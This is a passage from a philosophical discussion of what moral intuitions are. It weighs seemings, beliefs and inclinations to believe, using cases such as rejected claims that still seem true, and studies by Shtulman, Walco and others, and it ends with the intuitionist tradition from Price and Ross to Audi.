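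Bengson also argues that awareness of objects and properties could not explain why a particular claim seems true. Suppose you see a red sphere and a green cube, and they then exchange colours. You are aware of the same objects, colours and shapes, but something different now seems true. Similarly, when a dentist jokes with a suffering patient, pain and amusement are both present, but no one mistakes this for torture. Chudnoff could reply that you are aware of the redness *of the sphere*, or of one person's enjoyment *of* another's pain. But this is close to being aware that something is so, which makes it less clear what such awareness adds to Bengson's account.

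Koksvik divides the feel of an intuition into three aspects. The first is valence, the difference between seeming true and seeming false. If "torture for fun is wrong" seems true to someone and "torture for fun is permissible" seems false, Koksvik counts these as two different intuitions. The second is objectivity. It seems to Koksvik that cold, clear autumn days are better than warm, overcast ones, but he experiences this as a matter of taste, so it is not an intuition. The third is pushiness. Someone who intuits a claim feels pushed to believe it and has to make an effort to suspend judgment, which is easy for someone who merely entertains the claim.

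The requirement of objectivity is the most contentious of these in ethics. Some people think moral claims express attitudes and do not describe facts independent of anyone's mind. Koksvik can say that torture still *seems* objectively wrong to them, whatever their theory. But if one of them sincerely reports that it doesn't seem that way, Koksvik has to conclude that they have no intuition about torture, even though their response plays the same part in their moral thinking as other people's responses do in theirs.

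Koksvik also disagrees with Bengson about how intuitions vary. Someone might have a weak intuition that it is permissible to torture one innocent person to save twenty, and a strong intuition that it is permissible to do so to save a thousand, though both claims may be perfectly clear to them. Koksvik therefore thinks that strength cannot be the same as clarity, and he explains it as a difference in how hard the intuition pushes. He adds that Chudnoff's account cannot explain why some intuitions feel stronger than others. His example is persuasive, because people do describe moral intuitions as weak without being confused about what they are.

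### Are presentations different from seemings?

Bengson distinguishes presentations from seemings. He thinks that if something consciously seems to be the case, the person can put it into words at that moment, whereas a presentation may be harder to express. His moral example is a philosopher to whom an action appears bad in some specific way that she can't identify. "Impermissible" is too strong, and "of negative value" is too weak. That evening, while reading the eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price, she comes across the word "unfitting" and realises that this is what she had intuited. When she had the intuition, Bengson says, all that seemed true to her was that the action was morally problematic.

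A defender of seemings need not accept that people can always say how things seem to them. A portrait can seem wrong to someone who cannot yet tell that the eyes are too far apart. If seemings can be inarticulate in this way, the philosopher's experience was a seeming, and Bengson has described seemings in more detail without discovering another kind of state. He does not wholly oppose this reading. Some states that people call seemings, such as feeling attracted to a charismatic preacher's claim, plainly do not present anything as true. But Bealer never meant the word to cover every state that people report with "it seems".

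In *The Problem of Intuitive Presence*, Egler points out that the three theories agree that intuitions, like perceptual experiences, feel as if they reveal how things are. He raises a puzzle for all three. When you picture two circles crossing, it seems that any two circles have at most two points in common, even though you pictured only one pair. Similarly, a reader of the torture example may imagine one torturer and one victim, or nobody in particular, and yet it seems that torturing anyone for fun is wrong.

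The intuition covers much more than the reader has considered, and this needs explaining. The reader might have generalised from one case or might already believe the general claim, and either explanation would favour the belief account. Egler compares the puzzle to one about vision. An apple looks like a solid fruit, though light reaches the eye only from its front, and we do not seem to work out that it has a back. He recommends an "enactivist" solution, modelled on theories that explain perception through a person's practical grasp of how to explore things. The comparison suggests that an experience can go beyond what prompts it without conscious inference, but it does not settle whether moral intuitions get their generality from beliefs the person already holds.

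### Philosophers who do not find the state

Williamson finds no intellectual seeming in his own mind when he looks for one. He writes of the usual verdict on Gettier's cases, "I am aware of no intellectual seeming beyond my conscious inclination to believe". He reports the same about the contradictory principle of set theory from the previous section, though he resists that inclination because he knows better.

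Williamson allows that mathematical intuitions, for instance in geometry, can have a rich and even quasi-perceptual feel. His denial concerns the Gettier case, where he considers any mental imagery irrelevant. Moral verdicts appear more like the Gettier verdict than like geometrical intuitions. A person who reads about the surgeon may picture an operating theatre, but they don't read the wrongness off the picture as Albert seems to read symmetry off the folded circle. Chudnoff's most convincing examples are therefore of limited help in ethics.

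Sosa, whom Bengson also quotes, holds a view similar to Williamson's. He finds nothing that corresponds to visual experience, only the conscious thought of the proposition and an attraction to assent to it. Max Deutsch went further in 2019, writing that there is nothing it is like to have a philosophical intuition, because intuitions have none of the detail and structure of perceptual experiences. As McGahhey and Van Leeuwen point out in *Interpreting Intuitions*, Williamson and Sosa both accept that having an intuition feels like something. They deny only that it involves more than the feeling of being inclined to believe a claim, or of having it in mind.

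This brings them close to Koksvik's account. A felt push towards believing that torture is wrong sounds very much like a conscious inclination to believe it. Koksvik adds objectivity and valence, but Williamson could reply that these are part of *what* the person is inclined to believe, namely that torture really is wrong, and that no further feeling is needed.

Bengson replies to Deutsch that intuiting a claim feels quite different from wondering whether it is true. This is a good reply to someone who finds no feeling at all, but not to Williamson, because being inclined to believe a claim also feels different from wondering about it. A case in Bengson's earlier paper is more relevant. Dr Jones has a theory about why the Rocky Mountain locust disappeared, and has just read decisive evidence against it. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he still feels inclined to believe it because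 he badly wants it to be right, though he doesn't realise this. A moral version would be a meat-eater who feels inclined to believe that animals don't matter, although this doesn't strike them as true.

Bengson is right that these people have a felt inclination without an intuition. But Earlenbaugh and Molyneux don't count every inclination to believe as an intuition, so they can exclude inclinations due to wishful thinking. To show that an intuition is a separate state, Bengson needs the opposite case, in which a claim strikes someone as true but they feel no inclination to believe it.

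### The melody and the notes

Chudnoff thinks that Williamson does have intuition experiences but overlooks them because he is looking for the wrong thing. He suggests that thoughts and mental images make up an intuition in the way that clay makes up a statue. An intuition could then be a distinct kind of experience without being a separate item alongside those thoughts and images.

Chudnoff's best illustration is a melody. Hearing a melody is different from hearing a series of notes, because someone could hear each note and miss the tune. The notes amount to a melody when they are organised in the right way, for instance when the earlier notes raise expectations that the later ones fulfil. They do not cause a further sound. A listener who checked each note in turn, and then looked for the melody as one more sound, would conclude that there was no melody. Chudnoff thinks Williamson makes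 the same mistake, and should instead ask whether his thoughts about the case have come together in a new way.

In the torture example, the reader might think of someone screaming, of the torturer's enjoyment and of what it means to treat a person like that. On Chudnoff's view, these thoughts could at some point form an experience in which the wrongness of torture seems evident. This plausibly describes some moral thinking, particularly when a person comes to see an action differently after dwelling on its details. But a sceptic can accept this description and still say that the thoughts merely accompany or produce an inclination to believe. Bengson's review makes a related point from the other side of the debate, that intuitions might be distinct experiences that occur together with such thoughts but do not consist of them.

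Koksvik raises a different objection to Chudnoff's claim that all intuitions share a feel that sets them apart from other states. The intuition about torture and the intuition that "better than" is transitive are made up of very different thoughts, and it isn't clear why experiences with such different parts should feel alike. Chudnoff might say that every intuition includes some common ingredient. Koksvik replies that if this ingredient accounts for the whole of the common feel, nothing beyond it is distinctive of intuition, and if it doesn't, the rest of the feel still needs explaining.

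Chudnoff told Koksvik that the answer lies in how the parts are organised, which he calls their principle of unity. Melodies support this, since a tune on a flute and a different tune on a cello may have no notes in common, yet both sound like tunes. So Koksvik's objection does not refute the account, but it does expose a gap, because Chudnoff leaves open in his paper what the principle of unity for intuitions is. We can tell a listener roughly what to attend to to hear a melody. Williamson has no similar instruction for intuitions, so he doesn't know what he is supposed to have missed.

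Chudnoff's account also suggests another explanation of Williamson's report. When Albert stops thinking about circles, his intuition may end and leave only a belief or a conscious inclination to believe. Philosophers have discussed Gettier's cases since 1963, and one who returns to them now may find only that belief or inclination. The same may be true of torture, which most readers have long believed to be wrong. Nimtz's philosopher, who is bored by the hundredth retelling of a famous case, would then have no intuition experience. If so, unfamiliar cases are the best ones for introspection, and much of what people ordinarily call their moral intuitions may be beliefs and inclinations to believe, even if Chudnoff is right about the original experience.

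### Feelings that need interpreting

All the accounts so far assume that an intuition involves a particular proposition, which the person believes, is inclined to believe or has a sense is true. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen reject this assumption for many of the intuitions that thought experiments provoke. They think these are more like twinges or murky suspicions, which a person has to interpret before judging what, if anything, they support.

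Their main example is one of Gettier's own cases. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and apparently justified, but most people deny that he knows it.

McGahhey and Van Leeuwen ask us to imagine reading Gettier's example about Smith in 1963, convinced that knowledge is justified true belief. The first response, they say, is an uneasy sense that something is very wrong. The problem might be that Smith lacks knowledge, that his belief wasn't really justified or that the definition needs another condition. The reader settles on one of these explanations only after considering them in light of other beliefs. On their view, the uneasy feeling is the intuition,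 and "Smith doesn't know" is a later judgment.

The footbridge case may work the same way for some people. On first hearing of the shove, a person may feel that something is badly wrong before deciding what it is. They might decide that the act is impermissible, that it is permissible but only a callous person could do it, or that the story is too far-fetched to take seriously. A person who says "my intuition is that pushing him is wrong" would then be reporting an interpretation of that feeling.

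A second argument starts from how people's reports differ. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen cite experiments by Machery and colleagues, who gave Gettier cases to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States and found broadly similar responses. They take this as evidence of a common intuition. Yet philosophers disagree about its content. Williamson thinks it is a claim about what would be true if someone were in Smith's position, Anna-Sara Malmgren thinks it is about what is possible, and Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis think it is about what is necessary. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen argue that if everyone were conscious of the same proposition, it should not be so hard to identify.

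This argument is weaker than the first. People who say that it is raining know what they mean, even if linguists disagree about the structure of the sentence. Likewise, a reader can be clearly aware that Smith doesn't know without being able to give the logical form of that thought. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen reply that survey answers also change with the wording. In a study by Simon Cullen, participants were more likely to say that such a character "knows" when the alternative was "doesn't know" than when it was "only believes". But the options could affect how people report a clear intuition as well as how they interpret a vague one.

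Their third argument concerns fiction. "Hermione can cast spells" sounds right to readers of *Harry Potter*, and "Hermione has 42 fingers" sounds wrong. One reader will call the first sentence true. Another will say that it isn't true, since Hermione doesn't exist, but that it gets the story right. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen think that both readers had the same response and interpreted it through different views about fiction. Similarly, a nihilist and a believer in moral facts may both recoil from the surgeon's plan, but only the believer will conclude that it really is wrong.

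The case of the philosopher who eventually found the word "unfitting" is as consistent with this account as with Bengson's. Bengson says that her experience presented the action as unfitting from the start, and that she later found the word for it. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen could say that she began with a vague sense that something was wrong and gave it a definite meaning when she read Price. Her feeling that "unfitting" was what she had meant all along does not show which account is right, because a satisfying interpretation might produce the same feeling.

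McGahhey and Van Leeuwen claim only that many thought-experiment intuitions are like this, and they regard the number as a matter for empirical research. Their view is least plausible for general claims such as the one about torture, because the reader is given a sentence and asks whether it is true, so there is no need to search for a proposition. It is more plausible for unfamiliar cases, where people often sense that something is wrong before they can say what. If such feelings are intuitions, they are neither beliefs nor inclinations to believe a particular proposition, and no particular proposition yet seems true to the person who has them. They resemble unease, so they are a natural starting point for anyone who thinks that moral intuitions are emotional.

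### How far the conflicting reports can settle the matter

The reports would be compatible if Bealer and Chudnoff had a kind of experience that Williamson lacks. Koksvik notes that most philosophers consider this a poor solution. It is not absurd, since some people have vivid mental images and others report none. But it would be a surprising coincidence if the people with the experience were so often those whose theories require it. Bealer, Chudnoff, Bengson and Koksvik defend the view that intuitions are distinct experiences and report having such experiences, while Williamson and Sosa defend rival views and report finding none.

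Chudnoff is probably right that what people find by introspection depends partly on what they are prepared to find, so Williamson could have missed a seeming. But this applies to Chudnoff's own reports too. He says he knows what an inclination to believe feels like from wondering whether the US Senate would pass a decent health-care bill. When he considers a claim about sets that he knows to be false but still finds intuitive, he notices no such feeling. He concludes that he has the intuition without the inclination. Williamson could answer that an inclination to believe something one knows to be false may feel quite different from one about an open question, and that Chudnoff has overlooked it.

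Bengson concedes that introspection alone cannot settle whether his account is correct, because people may be unable to tell by introspection whether a state has all the features he lists. He uses this point to defend the account against people who find no presentations in themselves, but it also means that he cannot establish the account by reporting that he finds them in himself.

Introspective reports give some support to a more modest conclusion, that an intuition is not *merely* a standing belief or an unconscious disposition, at least in the episodes that Bealer describes. Almost everyone in this debate, apart from Deutsch, accepts that something conscious happens when a claim that at first seemed neither true nor false comes to seem obvious, and that this differs from accepting the claim on someone's word. This leaves open whether the conscious event is a seeming or a felt inclination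 to believe.

Chudnoff mentions a compromise on which an intuition is an inclination to believe, or a judgment, that also has presentational phenomenology. He doubts that this is coherent, but he rejects it because people can have an intuition with no inclination to believe it. People can't check this by introspection in ordinary cases, because they are usually also inclined to believe a claim that strikes them as true. They would have to consider cases in which someone has firmly rejected a moral claim that still seems true to them.

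## When a claim still seems true after it has been rejected

The standard example of a rejected claim that still seems true is the naive comprehension axiom in set theory. According to this axiom, every condition determines a set, or collection of things. For example, "is an even number" determines the set of even numbers, and "is a teapot" determines the set of teapots. Russell showed that the axiom leads to a contradiction, so its rejection can rest on a proof.

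Most sets are not members of themselves. The set of teapots, for example, is not a teapot. According to the axiom, the condition "is not a member of itself" also determines a set, R, whose members are all and only the things that are not members of themselves.

- If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for being in R, so it is not a member of itself.
- If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member of itself.

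Either way there is a contradiction, so R cannot exist and the axiom is false.

Bealer accepts the proof and does not believe the axiom, but he reports that it still seems true to him. He compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The line with the inward-pointing heads looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. An intuition persists, in the same way, if the person still has it after coming to believe the opposite. The argument from persistence runs as follows:

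1. Some people have the intuition that p while believing that p is false.
2. Some of these people do not also believe that p is true.
3. If having the intuition that p were a way of believing p, everyone who had the intuition would believe p.
4. So having the intuition that p is not a way of believing p.

The conjunction test concerned which sentences make sense, whereas this argument needs people who are actually in the state described.

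Koksvik (2011), in *Intuition, Belief and Rational Criticisability*, doubts that the axiom is intuitive in its usual wording and suggests another version, on which the Fs and the Gs form the same set if exactly the same things are F as are G. This sounds undeniable, but it brings back the contradiction. If F and G are both "not a member of itself", it follows that R is identical to R, and so that R exists. But readers may find this version undeniable only because they assume that the sets exist. The more cautious claim that the sets are identical *if* they exist is true, and nobody needs to reject it.

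An example of Sosa's, which Nimtz repeats, avoids this problem. It is the claim that if you take one grain of sand from a dune, a dune remains. Applied repeatedly, the claim implies that a dune would remain even with no sand left. Many people therefore reject it, but it seems as true to them as before.

### Moral illusions

Shelly Kagan, who argues against the ordinary moral limits on promoting the good, suggested in 1989 that some moral intuitions may be illusions. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares them to optical illusions that "do not lose their intuitive appeal even when theory tells us better".

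Suppose Anna has been a convinced act utilitarian for twenty years. She believes it would be right to push the large man off the footbridge, and she can answer the usual objections. But when she pictures the shove, it still seems wrong to her. If this description is accurate, Anna has a moral intuition she does not believe.

The argument doesn't depend on whether Anna is right about the shove, because either way she has the intuition without the corresponding belief. We can check the lines with a ruler and the axiom with a proof, but we have no comparable way to settle whether utilitarianism is true. If it is false, Anna's intuition is correct and her belief is mistaken.

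It matters how firmly the person has rejected the claim. Kauppinen is fairly convinced by the arguments against giving money to street beggars. Yet when a beggar asks politely on a rainy day, it sometimes seems to him that he really ought to give this time. His intuition may be persisting against his belief, or he may be starting to doubt that the general arguments apply to this person. In another, clearer example of his, a utilitarian believes that torture is justified in certain circumstances, but it still seems wrong to them.

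Intuitions can also persist when people suspend judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone faced with a paradox may have no settled view about any of its claims, though each still seems true. A student who has just heard the footbridge case and a good argument for utilitarianism may be in this position. If intuitions were beliefs, the student would believe both that pushing the man is wrong and that utilitarianism is true, and would be mistaken in reporting no view.

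### Could Anna believe both?

Anna is a counterexample to the belief account only if she does not also believe that the shove is wrong. Koksvik points out that philosophers have usually just asked readers to accept this without argument. Someone can come to believe that a claim is false without ceasing to believe that it is true, since even sensible people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. A defender of the belief account can say that Anna believes both that the shove is right and that it is wrong, and overlooks one of these beliefs when she describes herself. Koksvik thinks this would be a fairly minor drawback for an account that needs no new kind of mental state.

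His own argument does not rely on what Anna finds by introspection. It starts from what makes people irrational:

1. Anyone who believes both p and not-p is open to rational criticism for that alone, unless special circumstances excuse them.
2. Some people have the intuition that p while believing not-p.
3. Nobody is open to rational criticism just for that combination.
4. Some of the people who have it are not in circumstances that would excuse contradictory beliefs.
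5. So some of them do not hold contradictory beliefs. They believe not-p, so they do not believe p, although they have the intuition that p.

Someone who believed both that the Müller-Lyer lines were equal and that they were unequal would have a contradiction to resolve. But a person can believe without contradiction that the lines are equal while one still looks longer to them, and Anna seems to be in that position.

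Koksvik argues that an inability to get rid of the belief that the shove is wrong would not explain why Anna escapes criticism. Koksvik's example is a father who knows that his child is dead but cannot help believing that the child is alive. We might not blame him, but his beliefs are still irrational.

Another possible excuse for holding contradictory beliefs is that, as some philosophers think, people keep beliefs in separate compartments and so may never consider the two together. A utilitarian might believe in the lecture room that it is right to sacrifice one person for five, believe in a hospital that it is wrong, and never compare the two beliefs. This person may well have contradictory beliefs. But Anna can say in a single sentence that the shove seems wrong and that it isn't. As Koksvik argues, someone who can hold the intuition and the belief in mind together is not keeping them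 in separate compartments.

The premise most open to challenge is that nobody deserves criticism for the combination. Koksvik says this is a judgment about rationality, so it does not presuppose any view of what intuitions are. A defender of the belief account may suspect that we consider Anna rational only because we already picture her as not believing that the shove is wrong. If she kept finding excuses not to apply her theory, we might well criticize her for not having made up her mind. Koksvik could answer that this would be a criticism of her conduct. It is not irrational to fear a spider one knows to be harmless, but it would be irrational to give up something important to avoid it.

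### Partial beliefs and substitute beliefs

Perhaps Anna partly believes that the shove is wrong. David Armstrong took a similar view of visual illusions in 1968, when he described an inclination to believe what one sees as a belief held in check by a stronger one.

Koksvik's reply depends on degrees of confidence, measured from 0 to 1. A rational person's confidence in a claim and in its negation should not add up to more than 1. A logician who knows Russell's proof might have a confidence of 0.99 that the axiom is false, which leaves at most 0.01 for the axiom, a poor match for a strong intuition. When she learned the proof, her confidence in the axiom fell sharply, but the axiom still seemed about as true as before.

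The reply is weaker in ethics, because few utilitarians are as sure of their theory as logicians are of Russell's proof. If Anna is 0.8 confident that the shove is right, she can rationally be 0.2 confident that it is wrong, and this doubt may be part of what she reports. But if her confidence in utilitarianism rises to 0.95 and the shove seems just as wrong as before, her intuition cannot simply be her remaining doubt.

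The intuition might instead be a slightly different belief, such as the belief that there is *some reason* to think the shove wrong. Anna could hold this belief without contradicting herself. Koksvik answers that a person could reject any such substitute belief and still have the intuition. For example, someone who became convinced that reasons don't exist might deny having any reason to think the shove wrong, and it could still seem wrong to them.

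### Watson and the alibi

Nimtz agrees that people like Anna do not hold contradictory beliefs, but he sees no need for a new kind of mental state to describe them. He imagines that Dr Watson has concluded from the evidence that Moriarty murdered McDuff. Holmes then discovers that Moriarty was in London that night and cannot have done it. Watson might say that Holmes has convinced him, but that it still seems to him that Moriarty did it. The original clues still point to Moriarty, although the alibi outweighs them. Watson means that he would believe Moriarty guilty if he had only those clues.

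On Nimtz's view, Anna's remark similarly means that the footbridge case gives her some evidence that the shove is wrong, but she thinks the arguments for utilitarianism outweigh it. If she set those arguments aside, she would believe that the shove was wrong. On his mixed account, most people's intuition about the footbridge is therefore a belief, while Anna's is an inclination to believe.

This fits much of what people say about rejected intuitions. But Watson's inclination is a fact about what he *would* believe if he ignored the alibi, and he could have it while thinking about something else. Anna reports that the shove seems wrong at the moment she pictures it. The mixed account also implies that her intuition changed from a belief to a mere inclination when she became a utilitarian, though she may have noticed no change in how the case strikes her. Nimtz allows that a person can have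 the belief and the inclination together, so he could say that she had the inclination all along. But then he could identify the intuition with the inclination both before and after her conversion, as Earlenbaugh and Molyneux do, and would not need to say that some intuitions are beliefs.

Nimtz concedes that a defender of seemings could accept his account of the word "intuition" and still say that a seeming gives Anna her inclination. He says that refuting this would require explaining how thought experiments produce beliefs and inclinations without seemings, which he does not attempt in his paper.

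Pickford (2019), in *Intuition as a Capacity for a Priori Knowledge*, explains "it still seems to me" differently. He compares it to saying that a thing looks green because one doubts the lighting and does not want to commit to its being green. On this reading, the phrase expresses a tentative judgment. But Anna is confident that the shove isn't wrong, so she is not tentatively judging that it is. Pickford also suggests that in such cases a person's immediate judgment differs from their judgment after thorough reflection. If Anna makes both judgments at once, Koksvik's argument applies to them. If she drops the immediate one, Pickford still has to explain why the shove still seems wrong to her.

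### Intuitions that fade and beliefs that don't

Marcus William Hunt reads Bealer as relying on the claim that beliefs generally give way to strong contrary evidence and the claim that intuitions do not. He doubts both claims. A thoroughgoing utilitarian may lose both the belief and the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. And many beliefs resist evidence, including prejudices and smokers' optimistic beliefs about smoking. He adds that believing a claim and its negation may be incoherent, but that doesn't make it psychologically impossible.

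Koksvik already allows for that last point by assuming only that people who hold contradictory beliefs are usually open to criticism. Stubborn beliefs do not refute the argument from persistence either, because the optimistic smoker accepts the comforting claim, whereas Anna denies the claim that seems true to her.

Hunt's point about fading is more damaging. If intuitions were beliefs, we would expect them to fade when the beliefs do. A defender of seemings can explain some fading, because training can change how things seem, as when people learn to hear the separate notes in a chord. But Hunt suggests that only a small group of intuitions, perhaps mathematical ones, may persist, and that the rest could be beliefs. If so, the naive comprehension axiom is weak evidence about moral intuitions, and the case against treating them as beliefs depends heavily on how many utilitarians are like Anna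 and how many are like the ones Hunt describes.

### What Anna's case rules out

If Anna's description of herself is accurate, her intuition is not a belief that the shove is wrong. Narrower versions of the belief account, which require the belief to be occurrent, uninferred, or based only on competence with the concepts, do not fit her case either, because she does not have the belief at all. Her case also counts against Roeser's view that a moral intuition is an emotion containing a judgment, if making that judgment involves believing it.

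A claim can still seem true to someone who has rejected it. This is compatible with the view that intuitions are inclinations to believe and with the view that they are seemings. It is also compatible with Kauppinen's version of sentimentalism, because emotions can also persist when they conflict with a person's beliefs. It rules out only the version of the understanding account on which understanding produces a belief.

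Koksvik goes further, arguing that no belief would make a person irrational merely by being combined with an intuition. The same is true of experiences, such as that of a stick looking bent, and he takes this as strong evidence that intuitions are experiences. But inclinations share this feature. A dieter who has decided not to eat the cake is not irrational merely for being inclined to eat it, and someone who has firmly rejected a claim is likewise not irrational merely for being inclined to believe it. Koksvik's argument does not count against inclination accounts, which he sets aside in this paper.

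To refute Earlenbaugh and Molyneux or Nimtz, one would need a person to whom a rejected claim seems true but who has no inclination to believe it. Anna may say she is such a person. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux would answer that she is inclined to believe the claim but has a stronger inclination against it. Nimtz would answer that she would believe it if she set her arguments aside. It is hard to see what Anna could report to rule out both answers.

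### Slow answers to scientific questions

Psychologists have studied a related kind of persistence with scientific claims. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 undergraduates to judge whether 200 statements from ten areas of science were true or false, as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Half of the statements had the same answer in science as in untutored common sense, and the other half had conflicting answers. Among the conflicting statements, "ice is denser than water" fits common sense but is false, and "cold pennies are denser than hot pennies" is true but conflicts with common sense.

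The students were less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten areas. For fractions, they got 90 per cent of the ordinary statements right and 74 per cent of the conflicting ones, and took an average of about 3.5 seconds on the ordinary statements and 4.1 on the conflicting ones. For evolution, they got only 47 per cent of the conflicting statements right. Errors are weak evidence of persistence, because a student who answers wrongly may never have given up the old belief. Delays before correct answers are better evidence, and when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, the conflicting statements still took significantly longer in nine of the ten areas.

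They published a larger study in 2012, with 150 students who had taken more than three college courses in mathematics and science. Bonar reports in *science fact or fiction* that the students were again slower and less accurate on conflicting statements in every area. Students who knew more about an area took longer over its conflicting statements than those who knew less, which would be surprising if learning erased the earlier view.

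In later work, neither prompting nor teaching removed the delay. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, had 100 students judge 480 statements about life and matter, and showed some of them pictures between statements. Students who saw scientific pictures, such as force diagrams, were more accurate than those who saw everyday photographs, but no faster. Correct answers took an average of 1,064 milliseconds when science and intuition conflicted and 940 milliseconds when they didn't.

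In a second study, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics. Their accuracy on conflicting statements about that topic rose from 81 to 92 per cent. The delay shrank from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it shrank no more for the topic the students had studied than for the other. Shtulman and Young therefore attribute the change to familiarity with the task. They also cite a 2016 study in which science professors were slower and less accurate on such statements.

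Something of the earlier view evidently survives in people who know better, but we can't tell from the delays what it is. When a student hesitates before agreeing that air has weight, it may still seem to her that air weighs nothing, so that she has to overrule the seeming. She may instead feel inclined to answer "false" and have to resist, even though it doesn't seem to her that air weighs nothing. Or she may have a leftover belief that air is just empty space, which competes with what she learned at school. Any of these would slow her down. So would an ambiguity in the word "weight", and Shtulman and Young suggest that such statements bring both an everyday and a scientific sense to mind.

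The students may also not notice a delay of about an eighth of a second, whereas Anna notices and describes her intuition. The experimenters recorded answers and response times but did not ask the students whether the statements they had rejected still seemed true.

### Choosing the worse tray

People sometimes follow an intuition they recognise as mistaken, which psychologists call acquiescence. *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* (Walco and Risen, 2016) describes an experiment in which people win by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. One tray has 10 red marbles out of 100, and the other has 1 out of 9. The small tray gives the better chance, 11 per cent against 10, but the large one is tempting because it holds more red marbles. In the control condition, one tray has 1 red marble out of 10 and the other has 1 out of 9, so the chances are still 10 and 11 per cent but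 neither tray has more red marbles.

Walco and Risen published the full set of studies in 2017. Bownds (2017) reports in *When intuition overrides reason* that a third to a half of people went with their gut feeling even after showing they understood which choice was more likely to pay off.

So an intuition can influence what people do even after they have recognised that it is wrong. But the experiment records only choices, and a person might choose the large tray because ten red marbles are more appealing than one, even if it doesn't seem true to them that the large tray offers better odds. Walco also suggests, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, that people may give in to an intuition more readily when they can tell themselves that the case is special. They have then stopped rejecting the intuition, at least for that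 case. Kauppinen's thought that he ought to give to the beggar *this time* could be an example.

Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi (2021), in *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition*, went on to study the role of the intuition's strength, the type of task and differences between people. Researchers have since looked for acquiescence in moral dilemmas, but those results are harder to interpret because no calculation that everyone accepts settles whether to push the man, the way arithmetic settles which tray is better. A participant who refuses may simply believe that pushing him is wrong.

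No published experiment appears to test persistence directly in ethics by asking people who have rejected a moral claim whether it still seems true to them. Hunt cites Kenneth Boyd and Jennifer Nagel's 2014 remark that nobody had thoroughly investigated whether people's theories affect their intuitions. He thinks such a study would be difficult because the participants would need philosophical training, and researchers would have to follow them over time or rely on their memories of how cases once struck them.

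A modest study could still be useful. Researchers could ask convinced act utilitarians whether the shove is right, how confident they are, whether it nevertheless seems wrong to them, and whether they feel any pull to change their minds. They could ask again a few years later. If many participants answered as Anna would, and the shove seemed no less wrong to them as they grew more confident that it was right, it would be hard to maintain that moral intuitions are full or partial beliefs. Such people would also be a problem for the view that moral intuitions come from understanding, because Anna appears to understand the claim that the shove is wrong as well as people who accept it do.

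## Whether understanding a moral claim is enough to see that it is true

Anna understands the claim that the shove is wrong, but she rejects it. This is a difficulty for an old tradition in moral philosophy, according to which properly understanding a basic moral truth is enough to put someone in a position to know it. Philosophers in this tradition explain moral intuitions by what produces them, and compare having one to recognizing that a three-sided figure must have three angles.

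### From Price to Ross

In 1758, Richard Price answered Francis Hutcheson and David Hume, who traced moral judgment to sentiment. As Bedke reconstructs the argument, Price accepted the empiricist doctrine that simple ideas, which we cannot build out of other ideas, must come from some immediate power of perception. He thought that right and wrong were simple ideas, and that only the senses or the understanding could supply them. If "wrong" stood for a feeling that certain acts cause in us, the senses would be enough. But if wrongness is a real property of acts, the understanding must supply the idea, because we have no sensation of wrongness as we have of heat. Price called this use of the understanding "intuition".

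The argument assumes that wrongness is a real property of acts, which a sentimentalist need not accept. Price defended this assumption partly by appealing to appearances. He asked whether the eternal misery of an innocent being is truly wrong, imagined an opponent replying that it only appears wrong to us, and asked what reason the opponent had to doubt that it is as it appears. So Price already relied on something like a seeming, although he attributed it to the understanding.

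To guard against claims that only look self-evident, Sidgwick set four conditions a claim must meet to have the highest certainty we can get. It must be clear and precise, still look self-evident after careful reflection, and be consistent with everything else we accept as self-evident. Finally, other people, or at least the experts, must not deny it. He proposed, among other claims, that any one person's good matters as much as any other's, and that a rational person is bound to aim at the good generally and not just at some part of it. He derived utilitarianism from these claims and some further ones about what is good.

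Ross proposed a very different theory in 1930. He listed seven basic duties, which include keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude and not harming others. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each counts for or against an act but other duties can outweigh it. Ross thought these duties are self-evident in the way a mathematical axiom or a valid form of inference is. He thought people first see that particular promises matter, and through these cases come to see that promises matter in general. They also need a certain maturity to see the general principle.

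Ross did not think it self-evident what a person should do when duties conflict. In the transplant case, saving five lives counts in favour of operating and killing the young man counts against it. Ross would say that we can know both claims by understanding them but need judgment to decide which matters more, so the verdict that the surgeon must not operate does not come from understanding alone. H. A. Prichard, who made the comparison with the three-sided figure in 1912, did think that people could apprehend particular obligations immediately. Ross's view is more cautious, but it leaves out many of the responses that philosophers most often call moral intuitions.

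### What Audi means by "self-evident"

John Locke wrote that whoever understands the terms of a self-evident proposition assents to it, and Price held much the same view. If the duty to keep promises is self-evident in Locke's sense, then Sidgwick, who denied that this duty is basic, must have failed to understand it, which is hard to believe.

Audi's definition avoids this result. Anyone who adequately understands a self-evident truth has enough justification to believe it, and anyone who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it. Neither condition implies that people who understand the proposition *will* believe it. Sidgwick may have had enough justification to believe that promises matter in themselves, but failed to believe it because he was convinced of a conflicting theory.

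Whether understanding a moral claim is enough to see that it is true depends largely on what counts as adequate understanding. Audi (2018), in *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification*, argues that knowing what a sentence means is not enough for adequate understanding. Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, self-evidence, and understanding*, explains that it may also require reflection, thinking about particular cases and being able to draw certain inferences.

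A claim can be self-evident and still not seem true until someone has thought about it. One of Audi's examples is the claim that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. Most people's first reaction is that this is impossible. Then they think of a woman who carries an embryo made from her daughter's egg, and they see that it must be possible, without needing to know whether it has ever happened.

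The example shows why self-evidence differs from obviousness. A claim can be obvious to one person but not to another, whereas a self-evident proposition is self-evident no matter who considers it. Some obvious truths are also not self-evident. For example, it is obvious that a heavy object will fall if someone drops it, but people know this from experience.

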